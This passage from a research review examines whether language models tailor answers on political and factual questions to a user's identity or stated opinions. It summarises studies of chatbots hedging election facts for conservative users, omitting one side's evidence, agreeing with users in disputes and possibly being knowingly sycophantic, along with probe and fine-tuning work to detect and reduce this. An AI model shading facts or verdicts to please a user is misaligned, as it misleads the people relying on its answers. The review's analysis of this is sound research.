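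Identity also appeared in the system prompt, which models often treat as instructions, while the opinion appeared in the user's message. Fu and colleagues swapped the positions to check whether this mattered. They tested identity on one model and opinion on another, with 30 items each, and both effects remained. This check does not resolve the earlier concern that the prompt seemed to invite a tailored answer.

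### When identity and opinion appear together

When the prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, compared with 6.6 to 10.5 points for the two separate shifts added together. Part of this difference is expected, because conflicting signals, such as a conservative identity and a left-leaning opinion, should partly cancel out. But even when the two signals agreed, the average shift was only 5.4 to 6.4 points, so the second signal seems to have added little once a model had responded to the first.

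Sometimes a user's identity appeared to outweigh the opinion the user expressed. When a user from the group Pew calls "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, the answers of Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B shifted right by 6.9 and 6.8 points, respectively. If this result is sound, these models were matching their answers to the views associated with the user's group rather than simply agreeing with the user.

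There is reason to be cautious about this finding. GPT-4.1 wrote the opinions in the voice of each group, and at least one published example argues for the wrong side. In a supposedly right-leaning text about parental leave, a member of the "Outsider Left" ends by calling for paid leave to be a right. If many of the texts had this fault, some apparent conflicts between identity and opinion were not real conflicts. Fu and colleagues report that people checked the texts for invented facts and for fit with the assigned group. The AI judges also agreed with one another least when the prompt contained both signals.

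Six of the thirteen models moved less to the right for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for Committed Conservatives, even though Faith and Flag Conservatives are the more extreme group. Fu and colleagues read some of these replies and found that they were more detached, and described the text as aimed at a particular group instead of adopting that group's viewpoint. It is unclear why this happened for one conservative group and not the other.

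### What the replies left out

The table shows how often the judges found two of the kinds of bias they were looking for.

| Information in the prompt | Only one defensible position | One side's facts omitted |
|---|---|---|
| News item | 18% | 9% |
| News item and identity | 30% | 20% |
| News item and opinion | 38% | 28% |
| All three | 49% | 39% |

The news item always gave evidence for both sides, so the models had the facts they omitted. A stated identity alone roughly doubled how often they omitted facts. This resembles the selective use of evidence in directional motivated reasoning, but a speaker who privately gives both facts their full weight could also mention only the one the audience will like.

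Fu and colleagues point out that stating an identity alone produced fewer of these faults than stating an opinion did, even though the models' overall positions had clearly shifted. A user who sees only one such reply may find it reasonably balanced and not realize that a different user would get a different answer.

The results for loaded framing and unsupported moral judgements are less useful, because the judges found both in most replies even when the prompt contained only the news item. The prompt asked for an opinion, so some moral judgement was to be expected.

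All these figures depend on AI judges, and two of the three judge models were also among the thirteen tested. Three people rated a sample of 100 replies to prompts that stated both an identity and an opinion, and their scores correlated with the judges' scores at 0.63. This agreement is strong enough to support the general direction of the results but not small differences between models. The study also placed every reply on an American left-right scale, using voter groups from 2021, so it is weak evidence about countries whose politics divide along other lines.

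### Identities assigned to the model

An assigned persona is the closest thing a model has to a human partisan's identity. Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with five models, telling each to adopt the identity of an Outsider Left voter, a politically mixed "Stressed Sideliner" or a Faith and Flag Conservative.

The persona accounted for 11 to 25% of the variation in a model's political position, and the user's identity for 4 to 15%. The persona clearly mattered more in three of the models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3. But it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could shift the model's position.

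In the models, the effects of the persona and the user's identity mostly added together. If the persona worked like group loyalty, one would expect the effect of the user's identity to depend on the persona. A person protecting a conservative identity, for example, should move more readily toward a fellow conservative than toward a left-wing opponent.

In an earlier study, *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) interpreted assigned personas more boldly, drawing on social identity theory, which holds that people who see themselves as members of a group tend to favour it and view other groups less positively. They gave GPT-4o twelve statements from the Political Compass Test, six they classed as Republican and six as Democratic, and asked it 100 times how much it agreed with each, on a scale from −3 to +3.

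| Identity assigned to GPT-4o | Agreement with Republican statements | Agreement with Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

When GPT-4o answered as a Republican, its agreement with Republican statements rose by 2.43 points and its agreement with Democratic ones fell by 2.97. Dong and colleagues called the rise "ingroup bias" and the fall "outgroup bias", and found similar patterns in three other models. But the statements were about policies and values, such as whether marijuana possession should be a crime, not about Democrats or Republicans as people. Rejecting the other party's policies is part of holding consistent political views and need not involve hostility toward its members.

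The Republican prompt gave GPT-4o a party label and also instructed it to hold the political opinion that government should "provide fewer services and leave things up to the free market". When Dong and colleagues used only the label or only the description of beliefs, the patterns remained but were much weaker.

The Democratic persona changed GPT-4o's answers much less than the Republican one, as did the Democratic preamble in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. GPT-4o already agreed with the Democratic statements at 2.43 out of a possible 3, so its agreement could not rise much. Because the same imbalance appears when the identity is assigned to the model instead of the user, it cannot by itself be evidence that a model is trying to please a conservative user.

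## How identity moves models' answers on contested questions of fact

Questions of fact are a stronger test than policy questions of whether identity distorts a model's answers. A user's politics can be a reason to recommend a different tax policy, but they don't affect how dangerous a vaccine is or how secure an election is.

Suppose two users ask whether many non-citizens voted in the 2020 US presidential election. The model could answer "no" to one and "yes" to the other. It could also answer "no" to both, but less confidently to one of them. It could keep the verdict and confidence the same but select different facts, citing investigations that found no evidence of such voting to one user and weaknesses in how states check citizenship to the other. Or it could change only the tone, for example by first telling one user that their worry is understandable.

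A change in the verdict or the confidence is an error, because the model has the same evidence about the election in both conversations. Selecting different facts is an error if it misleads one of the users. A change in tone is usually harmless, although a user who reads three sentences about their "concerns" before reaching the "no" may be less sure of the answer.

### Verdicts

Kearney and colleagues looked for changes in a model's answers by placing real conversations before 132 politically charged yes-or-no questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. The conversations came from 1,396 people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and classed each answer as more typical of a liberal or a conservative.

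Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave more conservative answers when the earlier speaker was older, or was Black rather than White. They gave more liberal answers when the speaker was a woman or a non-binary person rather than a man, or was Hispanic rather than White.

The average shifts were small. In the paper's graph for gender and ethnicity, none is larger than 0.15 in log odds. A shift of that size would raise the probability of an answer from 50% to 54%. Each model answered every question after every conversation, which makes more than a million prompts, enough for very small differences to be statistically significant. Larger shifts on individual questions can also cancel out in an average.

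American stereotypes explain most but not all of these directions. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, so a model that inferred politics from ethnicity should have given Black participants more liberal answers. But nearly all the Black participants were from Africa, and the models may have responded to their nationality, their religion or what they talked about. The original researchers had also asked some participants to discuss their values or something controversial, and those people may have stated their political views. The study shows that a model's answer to a factual question can depend on who talked to it beforehand, but not that the model identified a group and adapted to that group.

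Some of the questions also have no agreed answer, such as whether bans on assault weapons significantly reduce mass shootings. Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. When a model is limited to "Yes" or "No" on such a question, the two answers may be almost equally likely, in which case almost any change to the prompt could change its answer.

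Bisbee and colleagues tested political identity more directly. In early 2026, they used DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate users who discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) and with xAI's Grok. The simulated users represented five political types, from an anti-establishment progressive to a populist right-wing activist. Each type had sympathetic, curious and confrontational versions, and the researchers ran every version 100 times. The simulated users never named their ideology, but they argued for their views and tried to persuade the chatbot. At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions.

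| Question | What the researchers counted | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in 2020? | Replies that explicitly said "no" | 60–70% for extreme conservatives, over 85% for centrists and liberals | About 65% for extreme conservatives, about 75% for liberals |
| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | Replies that explicitly said "no" | Nearly 100% for everyone | Over 90% for most users, 85–90% for some extreme conservatives |
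| What is the main cause of global warming? | Replies that mentioned natural causes | Generally under 10%, with no political pattern | Under 20%, slightly more for conservatives |

Only the election answers changed much, mostly through hedging. Some simulated users had just argued that regulators were financially compromised and that calling vaccine scepticism misinformation was censorship, but ChatGPT still almost always rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good.

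Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt to users where a question leaves room for hedging, and that OpenAI and xAI have strong reasons to prevent medical misinformation. The pattern resembles Kunda's finding that people believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows. But a model trained specifically not to cast doubt on vaccines would produce the same pattern without weighing any evidence.

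The climate question separates identity from opinion better than the other two, because climate was not one of the assigned subjects. The chatbots could have inferred from the rest of the conversation that a populist conservative probably doubted that humans cause global warming, but their answers barely changed. The same users had complained that people treated concerns about non-citizen voting unfairly, so the shift on the elections question could be a response to what they said rather than to conservatives as a group.

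### Confidence and agreement

Bisbee and colleagues also asked both chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident we can be that the 2020 elections were secure, that global warming is man-made, and that vaccines don't cause autism. Both gave different ratings for the same facts depending on the user's apparent ideology.

A user's identity can move a model's answers without changing its verdict, as happened with Grok. In the published graph, Grok's average confidence was above 75 on elections, above 90 on climate and above 95 on vaccines for all five political types. The share of its answers that were exactly 100 varied more clearly with ideology.

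Even so, small differences near the top of the scale can matter. A drop from 99% to 90% cuts the odds from 99:1 to 9:1, and justifying it would take evidence eleven times as probable if the claim were false as if it were true. But a chatbot's percentages may not be precise enough to interpret this way.

ChatGPT's confidence in the elections differed even between extreme and mainstream conservatives. When Bisbee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the speaker from an opening message, it often confused the two groups. They concluded that a chatbot in conversation picks up subtle cues that an explicit classifier misses. However, the chatbot may simply have had more information, because it gave its confidence rating after reading the whole conversation, while the classifier saw only the first message.

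Agreement is harder to interpret than confidence. According to the study's abstract, the chatbots moved toward endorsing the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. One measure of agreement was a code word the simulated user wrote when it judged that it had convinced the chatbot. GPT-4o reviewed the conversations and found that the simulated users rarely gave up their positions, so the agreement did not come from them adopting the chatbots' views.

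But many of the positions were not false, and some were not claims of fact. The populist conservative held that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, and the mainstream liberal held that US elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself, so these percentages are a poor measure of how often users received false information.

Measured by the code word, all five political types reached agreement less often when they were confrontational (50–89% of conversations) than when they were sympathetic (68–98%), whereas the abstract says that pandering was strongest with confrontational users. The effect of tone therefore depends on the measure. The lower agreement rates do not show that the chatbots adapted less to confrontational users, because a confrontational character may be harder to satisfy.

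### Selection of facts and sources

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT's memories and user-written custom instructions, which both carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. They created one profile that supported gun control, legal abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and another with the opposite views. Neither profile named a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects, with each profile and without one.

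When users asked ChatGPT for three things that would improve America, it gave the one with conservative custom instructions recommendations that included finishing border barriers and cutting regulation. For the one with liberal instructions, it recommended investing in clean energy and introducing automatic voter registration. These recommendations depend partly on values, so the difference is not necessarily an error.

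The replies to two other questions come closer to presenting different facts to different users. Every reply said that voter registration should be necessary, but only the replies to the liberal profile and to the user without a profile discussed problems with the current system. When the researchers asked how immigration shapes a country's identity, the reply based on conservative custom instructions added that some people think large-scale immigration can lower wages and strain public services. The replies about the effects of climate change and recent scientific developments were nearly the same for everyone.

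The study is small, with only one reply per condition for most questions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured the share of distinct words that each pair of replies had in common. On average, the two replies to the conservative profile, one using memory and the other custom instructions, overlapped by 0.23. When both profiles used memory, the conservative and liberal replies overlapped by 0.24. So by this measure, two replies to the same profile were no more alike than replies to opposite ones. The border barriers and clean energy are better evidence of an effect than the vocabulary, but the researchers would need to repeat each question many times to separate the profile's influence from chance.

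While the researchers were trying to get these users' conservative views into ChatGPT's memory, it answered their objections to vaccination and diversity programmes with counterarguments. After 20 messages against diversity programmes, it still had not saved the view, and the researchers had to tell it to remember.

A model can also affect which facts people see later by sending them to different sources. Bisbee and colleagues asked models for news recommendations and sorted the outlets using ratings from AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news organisations. The two conservative types of user received 95% of Grok's recommendations of right-wing outlets. They would have received 40% if Grok had treated all five types alike. The two liberal types received 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets. ChatGPT also tailored its suggestions, but it recommended liberal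 and centrist outlets to a wider range of users, as Grok did with conservative outlets.

Book recommendations followed a similar pattern, and the models appeared to rely on stereotypes about who reads what. The populist conservative received 66% of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell. Orwell was a socialist, but many conservatives cite *1984* as a warning about government power.

Someone who wants to check a disputed claim needs the most reliable source on that question, and that source is the same whatever their politics, even if they might reasonably want a newspaper that shares their outlook.

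### Tone and vocabulary

Some of the evidence on vocabulary comes from real users. Bisbee and colleagues analysed 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with older versions of ChatGPT. They listed 60 pairs of politically marked terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored each side of a conversation from −1 for entirely liberal terms to +1 for entirely conservative ones. They excluded conversations where the user asked for a particular political perspective.

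When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. The figure hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the subject, the country and the version of ChatGPT. It rose to 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same person. A person's political identity seldom changes between conversations, so this suggests that ChatGPT was responding more to the words in each conversation than to a fixed impression of the user.

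Repeating somebody's terms is also normal in conversation and helps make clear that both people are talking about the same thing. A reply can use the phrase "voter fraud" and still accurately say there was very little of it. This part of the study did not check whether the facts changed with the wording, so it shows a change in tone but not an error.

### What the model knows about the user

A model can adapt to a user's politics only if it has some idea of what they are. Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual ones. The students wrote an average of 90 messages each, mostly about things like coursework, travel and food.

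Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini then explained one possible government policy on each of ten subjects, including abortion, taxes and election integrity. For each subject, a model wrote one explanation with the student's conversation history and one without it. The students rated each explanation from 1 to 4 for how similar it was to their own views, without knowing which one was written with their history. They also rated how accurately the models had guessed their politics.

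The history alone made no significant difference to how closely the explanations matched the students' views. The match was closer when the model had guessed a student's politics well. A "very accurate" guess was associated with a match about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 mini than when the model had offered no guess. So a long history doesn't necessarily make a model mirror someone's politics if it reveals little about those politics.

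However, the students supplied both ratings, and a student who rates everything highly would call the guess accurate and the explanation similar to their views even if the model had not adapted. The analysis compared students with one another and did not fully account for this. The analysis also concerned policies, so it cannot show whether the models would have changed a factual claim.

In a second test, Jain and colleagues asked five models for advice about situations in which members of an online forum had judged that the user behaved badly. They measured how often each model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. A short profile of the user, with an instruction to personalise the reply, raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Neither the profile nor the full history changed the rate significantly for GPT-5.1.

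Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable even after long conversations that contained nothing about the user. So if a study compares replies after a political conversation with replies after no conversation, some of the difference may come from the length of the prompt. Kearney et al. and Bisbee et al. avoided this problem by comparing conversations with other conversations.

### Whether developers' tests would detect the change

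Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released studies within weeks of each other, both presented as evidence that their models are not ideologically biased. OpenAI's 2025 test varied the political slant of the question and counted a reply as biased if it amplified that slant. Anthropic's 2025 test compared replies to matching requests from opposite political sides. Neither test kept the question the same while varying only the information the model had about the user.

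A model could therefore do well on Anthropic's test and still adapt its factual claims to the user. It could help a conservative and a liberal equally well with their arguments, which is what the test measures, but give them different estimates of the same crime rate.

Outside tests of balance have a similar limit. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 *Washington Post* investigation in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. These figures measure each model's overall balance, not whether its answers depend on who is asking. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5 leaned left on abortion when it knew nothing about the user but moved right for conservative users, so the same model can lean consistently in one test and adapt to users in another.

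Balance is also the wrong aim for many questions of fact. A model that gave equal space to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead users, even though it treated them all the same. A test of factual answers has to check them against the evidence as well as compare the answers given to different users.

Some researchers test directly whether a reply depends on the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a scale for comparing a reply written for a user with a stated preference against a generic reply to the same question. The top score of 5 means the personalised reply is as balanced and comprehensive as the generic one. But a reply can get the lowest score just for mentioning the preference, even if its facts are the same. For factual questions, it would be better to score the verdict, the confidence and the omitted facts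 separately.

Cen, whose team studied models' answers during the 2024 election, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots could give a fairly generic first answer to a political question and let the conversation shape later ones. This would keep a stored profile or a guess about the user from influencing the first reply. It would help less in cases like Bisbee and colleagues' experiment, where simulated users asked about non-citizen voting only after a long argument.

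## Whether the reasoning changes or only the stated answer

Kunda's theory is about how people reach a conclusion, so a changed answer alone doesn't show directional motivated reasoning. Someone who gives a different answer may have reasoned differently, or may have reasoned as usual and then given an answer that doesn't match their conclusion. Researchers who study people have this problem too, because partisans sometimes give survey answers they don't believe.

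### Partisans who know better

In 1988 the American National Election Study asked people whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. More than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Many political scientists took gaps like this to mean that supporters of the two parties believed different things about the economy.

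In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested another explanation, that partisans often treat a factual question as a chance to support their side. In 2004 and 2008 they asked representative samples of Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate and the share of people without health insurance. They offered some participants, chosen at random, $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008 another group wasn't paid but was asked to be as accurate as possible. A time limit made it hard to look up answers.

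The payments and the message both significantly reduced the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Being paid doesn't inform anyone of the unemployment rate, so some partisans must have known an answer less flattering to their party, or been able to work one out. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran similar experiments with broadly consistent results. They also paid for "don't know" answers, which gives people who are only guessing in their party's favour a reason to admit it.

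Paying partisans for correct answers may have changed how they reasoned rather than how honestly they answered. According to Prior and colleagues, an answer depends on what people have stored in memory, how hard they search for it, what they infer if they find nothing, and whether they report the result faithfully. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might infer that it is high because a Republican is president. With a dollar at stake, she might notice that this is a poor rule and use a better one. Her unpaid answer would still have been sincere, because she believed the conclusion her slanted reasoning had produced.

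The payment experiments therefore show that partisans disagree less about the facts than ordinary surveys suggest, but they don't show how much of the extra disagreement in those surveys comes from slanted reasoning and how much from insincere answers.

### Belief, reasoning and report in a model

When a model answers a Democrat and a Republican differently, the change could be in its report, its reasoning or its belief. If only the report changes, the model states a different answer but its own estimate stays the same. If the reasoning changes, the model recalls different facts or applies different standards on the way to its answer. If the belief changes, the estimate itself differs. Directional motivated reasoning requires changed reasoning that leads to a changed belief, whereas accommodating an audience requires only a changed report.

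An experimenter can't pay a model to answer accurately, but can tell it that only accuracy counts. When Shapira and colleagues did this, users' mistaken opinions still influenced answers that the users would never see, which is some evidence that the answers were not purely insincere.

### Human experiments rerun on models

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* looked for human motivated reasoning in ten models by rerunning four American political experiments, originally done with 8,558 human participants in total. Each experiment tried to give some people a directional goal and others an accuracy goal, and compared their opinions.

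One of the four, by Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook, was about a 2007 energy law. The experimenters varied which parties appeared to support the law. They told some participants that they would later have to justify belonging to their party, to make party loyalty more important to them. They told others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, to make them want to be accurate. People who expected to defend their party membership moved toward their party's position, and those who expected to defend their opinion did not.

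The other experiments paired fracking with carbon nanotubes, oil drilling with the legal status of young immigrants, and tax cuts with an education bill. In the last two, participants also rated the strength of arguments for and against each policy. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, people rated the arguments for their party's position as stronger only when the text described the parties as deeply divided. Those ratings come close to measuring the selective scrutiny that Kunda described.

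The researchers gave each model the original texts and questions, and planned 3,574 responses per model across 73 experimental conditions. They then used Kendall's tau to measure whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same in the models. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs of conditions that people and the model rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

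The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, which means the model ordered about three-quarters of the pairs the same way people did. Most were much lower. Of the 22 correlations the researchers could calculate for support, only three were positive and statistically significant. On taxes and education, none was above 0.22.

Another 18 correlations were missing because a model had too often failed to answer in at least one condition. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku often declined to answer, but only in the conditions that asked it to justify party membership, which is sensible because the model belongs to no party. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, six models often declined in the control conditions, which asked for an opinion without supplying any arguments. The instructions therefore influenced whether some models answered, even where they did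 not affect the answers as they affect people's.

The models' ratings of argument strength also differed from people's. Their correlations with human ratings were between 0.23 and 0.52 on drilling and immigration, but no higher than 0.18 on taxes and education. In the second of these experiments, most models' ratings varied considerably between conditions even though the arguments were the same. Either the surrounding text or chance caused this variation, which did not match the pattern that partisans show.

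People's opinions closely followed their own ratings of the arguments, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two experiments. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.39, but they rose to 0.79 and 0.65 when the researchers asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. Writing out its reasoning seems to have tied this model's opinions more closely to the arguments, though it may only have made the ratings and opinion scores more consistent with each other. Across the models the researchers tested this way, written reasoning did not make the results more like people's.

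### What the null result covers

The main runs did not give the models a political identity. A model told to justify its party membership has no membership to justify if it has no party and doesn't know the user's. The weak correlations are good evidence that such instructions alone don't create humanlike directional goals in these models, but they don't show what happens when a user writes "I am a Republican".

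The researchers also ran a test that gave some models a demographic profile including a party. The correlations with human results were again low, all below 0.24. But the test covered only fracking and carbon nanotubes, and nanotubes are barely a partisan issue. Nearly all the models had supported both technologies in every condition of the main runs, so there was little variation to compare. The comparison also had only twelve conditions, which made it insensitive. Even GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.50 on this experiment in the main runs was not statistically significant.

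The researchers assigned the profile to the model as a persona. Telling the model the user's party instead, and asking it to rate the same arguments, would have been a much better test of whether a user's identity changes a model's reasoning.

### Whether the model had a better answer available

A probe can sometimes help show whether a model's belief has changed or only its stated answer. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that have popular but false answers. The model had to choose between a true answer and a false one. The prompt told it that the user was, for example, a Hindu, a senior citizen or a person with a PhD. The model's accuracy varied by up to 3.8% across 18 identities. On the full benchmark of about 800 questions, that would be about 25 to 30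 answers.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Probes using the ten best heads were 86–87% accurate whatever the user's identity. The researchers concluded that the identity affects which answer the model gives but leaves its factual knowledge intact.

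The model seems to have changed only its stated answer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the two figures make it appear. An average over ten heads tends to vary less than a single set of answers, so the averaging may account for some of the stability. The average can also stay stable while the probe's readings on individual questions change, if new errors offset new correct readings. A more informative test would look only at the questions where the model changed its answer and check whether the probe's reading changed too. Even then, the model might not use the information that the probe reads.

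The identities also didn't include political parties, and most false answers on TruthfulQA are common misconceptions that don't belong to any one group. Accuracy varied most with the user's education. So the study shows that an irrelevant fact about the user can make a model less accurate, but not that the model moves toward what the user's group wants to be true.

Training can also show whether a model could have given a better answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a model to resist users who pressed a view on true-or-false questions. They never gave it the correct answers. For each question, the model produced a group of responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group would answer. They based the reward on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that rewards answers that are more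 common than the group predicted, as well as accurate predictions.

Before this training, the model changed its answer under pressure 23% of the time, and afterwards only 4%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The reward contained no information about which statements were true, so the model must already have been capable of most of the better answers. However, a related rule that also gives a higher reward for rarer answers reduced sycophancy too, so part of what the model learned may have been to move away from whatever the user was urging.

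This training could have changed the reasoning or only the reported answer, as could the dollar in the survey experiments. The chain of thought can help distinguish these. If the model argues there that a statement is true but then answers "false", the answer changed after the written argument or was chosen without regard to it. That would be a poor example of Kunda's process, in which people need an argument that supports the conclusion they want. If the model instead argues that the statement is false, either the user's view biased its reasoning or it wrote an argument for an answer it had already chosen.

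### Predicting a switch before the reasoning begins

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs that a model settles on its answer early and justifies it afterwards, which they call motivated reasoning. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, algebra and common sense, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. Some hints said that an expert had indicated the answer, some placed the answer in an earlier reply that appeared to be the model's own, and some marked an option as correct in the prompt's formatting. They labelled each response by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint.

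| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A different option from the hinted one | The hinted option |
| Resistant | A different option from the hinted one | The same answer as before |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

Suppose a model chooses A when there is no hint. If it switches to B after a hint for B, the response is "motivated". If it stays with A despite that hint, the response is "resistant". If the hint is for A and the model chooses A again, the response is "aligned". Motivated and aligned responses can look the same to a reader, because in both the model argues for the hinted option, often without mentioning the hint.

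Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict the label from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. Given one motivated response and one other response, both chosen at random, the probes scored the motivated one higher 65 to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the task was only to separate motivated responses from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which had read all the reasoning. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

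For one model and one type of hint, they also measured how accurately a probe could identify the option named in the hint as the reasoning progressed. Accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its final answer.

These results are consistent with the model committing to an answer first and justifying it afterwards, but they also have simpler explanations. A model is easier to sway when it is unsure, so a probe could predict many switches just by detecting uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features the probes use or whether those features cause the behaviour. The hinted option was also easy to recover at the end of the reasoning when the model had not followed the hint, so recovering it there does not show that it determined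 the answer.

### Whether this is Kunda's motivated reasoning

The label "motivated" depends only on whether the answer changed. Nobody checked whether the model had recalled different facts or applied a different standard of evidence, so the label can't show that the reasoning had the bias Kunda described.

Nor does it show that the model had a directional goal. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a reasoner who only wants to be right should often follow it. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 40%, B 35%, and the other two options 25% between them. An expert who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes fall equally on the other three options, chooses B. The probability of B should then be:

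(0.35 × 0.8) / (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.067) = 87%

The model should switch from A to B, and Mirtaheri and Belkin would label the response "motivated". If the model never mentions the expert in its reasoning, its account of why it chose B is misleading. But omitting a source is a different fault from distorting the evidence to reach a conclusion one wants.

The hint that appeared as the model's own earlier reply comes closer to creating a directional goal, since people often want to defend what they have already said. It also caused the most switches. But the prompt then included a request to explain the reasoning, which the model could have treated as a request to defend that reply.

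The models were more likely to switch from their original answer on common-sense questions than on algebra problems. This resembles constraint by evidence, one of the five marks of motivated reasoning in people, though the models may have been surer of their algebra. If a model's answer were fixed before it wrote anything, its reasoning could not constrain its conclusion in the way Kunda described. Probes that rank cases correctly 65 to 82% of the time are not accurate enough to show that the answer was fixed.

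None of the hints named a group. An experimenter could use the same method with "I am a Republican" in place of the hint, and train a probe to predict whether the model's verdict on a contested claim will change. But a party label doesn't specify an answer, so the model would have to infer which answer the group prefers.

### Asking a model to disregard what it knows

If a model keeps its own estimate and only reports a different one to suit the user, it might be able to give the original when asked. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. They wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning up after cooking. Every prompt contained both people's accounts in full, and only the order of the accounts and which one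 the user called "my side" varied. The model had to choose a side in one word.

Both models strongly favoured the user. For GPT-4.1, the average effect in log odds was 9.3, so its odds of siding with a particular person were typically about 11,000 times higher when that person was the user. The effect was even larger for Qwen. However, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

Christian and Mazor then told the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the user's side. Qwen still strongly favoured the user under all three instructions. GPT-4.1 became less biased under the last two, but became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic.

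The same thing happened when the models had to make decisions about other people, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers compared each answer with the model's answer when the prompt left out the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blind answers by an average of 3.9 in log odds. The difference grew to 4.6 when the researchers told it to ignore race and gender, and to 9.2 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. These instructions reduced the models' average preference for some groups, but made individual decisions less like the blind ones.

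Showing the model an answer from a blinded copy of itself helped much more. For the disputes, this copy received the same two accounts with "my side" and "their side" replaced by random letters. The original model usually adopted the copy's answer, which greatly reduced the bias toward the user. Some bias remained, because GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%.

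Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had seen an unbiased answer and rejected it. That goes further than the evidence. If knowing the user's side had changed a model's own judgement, the model would also have doubted a copy more when it disagreed with that judgement. Sincere partisans likewise find a second opinion more convincing when it agrees with their own. The difference shows that the models were still biased, but not that they believed the copy and overruled it anyway.

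The failure of the instructions is more informative, because it suggests that these models had no unbiased verdict on the dispute that they could produce on request. That makes it less likely that only the stated answer changed. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on TruthfulQA. A model may have learned the answer to a factual question in training, and a user's identity may affect only whether it gives that answer. A dispute between two roommates requires a new judgement, and the user's side can influence that judgement as the model forms it. But the models had to answer in one word, so the experiment could not examine their reasoning. A model that reasons at length might also have followed the instructions better.

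An inability to set information aside also isn't evidence of a motive. Hindsight bias, for example, affects people with no stake in the outcome.

### Withholding the user's identity

A model can't respond to information it never receives, so withholding the cue should work better than telling the model to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues built a system that finds statements of identity in a prompt and, before the model answers, removes those that aren't needed to answer the question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the variation in accuracy between identities by an average of 77% across three models, while an instruction not to use the user's identity reduced it by 11%. On a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, the system reduced the variation by 57%, while the instruction increased it by 32%.

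The system has to recognise when an identity is relevant to the question. In one case it wrongly removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. It would also have to keep the user's party in a question about the date of a primary. Because the method removes explicit statements of identity, it offers less protection when a model infers the user's politics from a long conversation.

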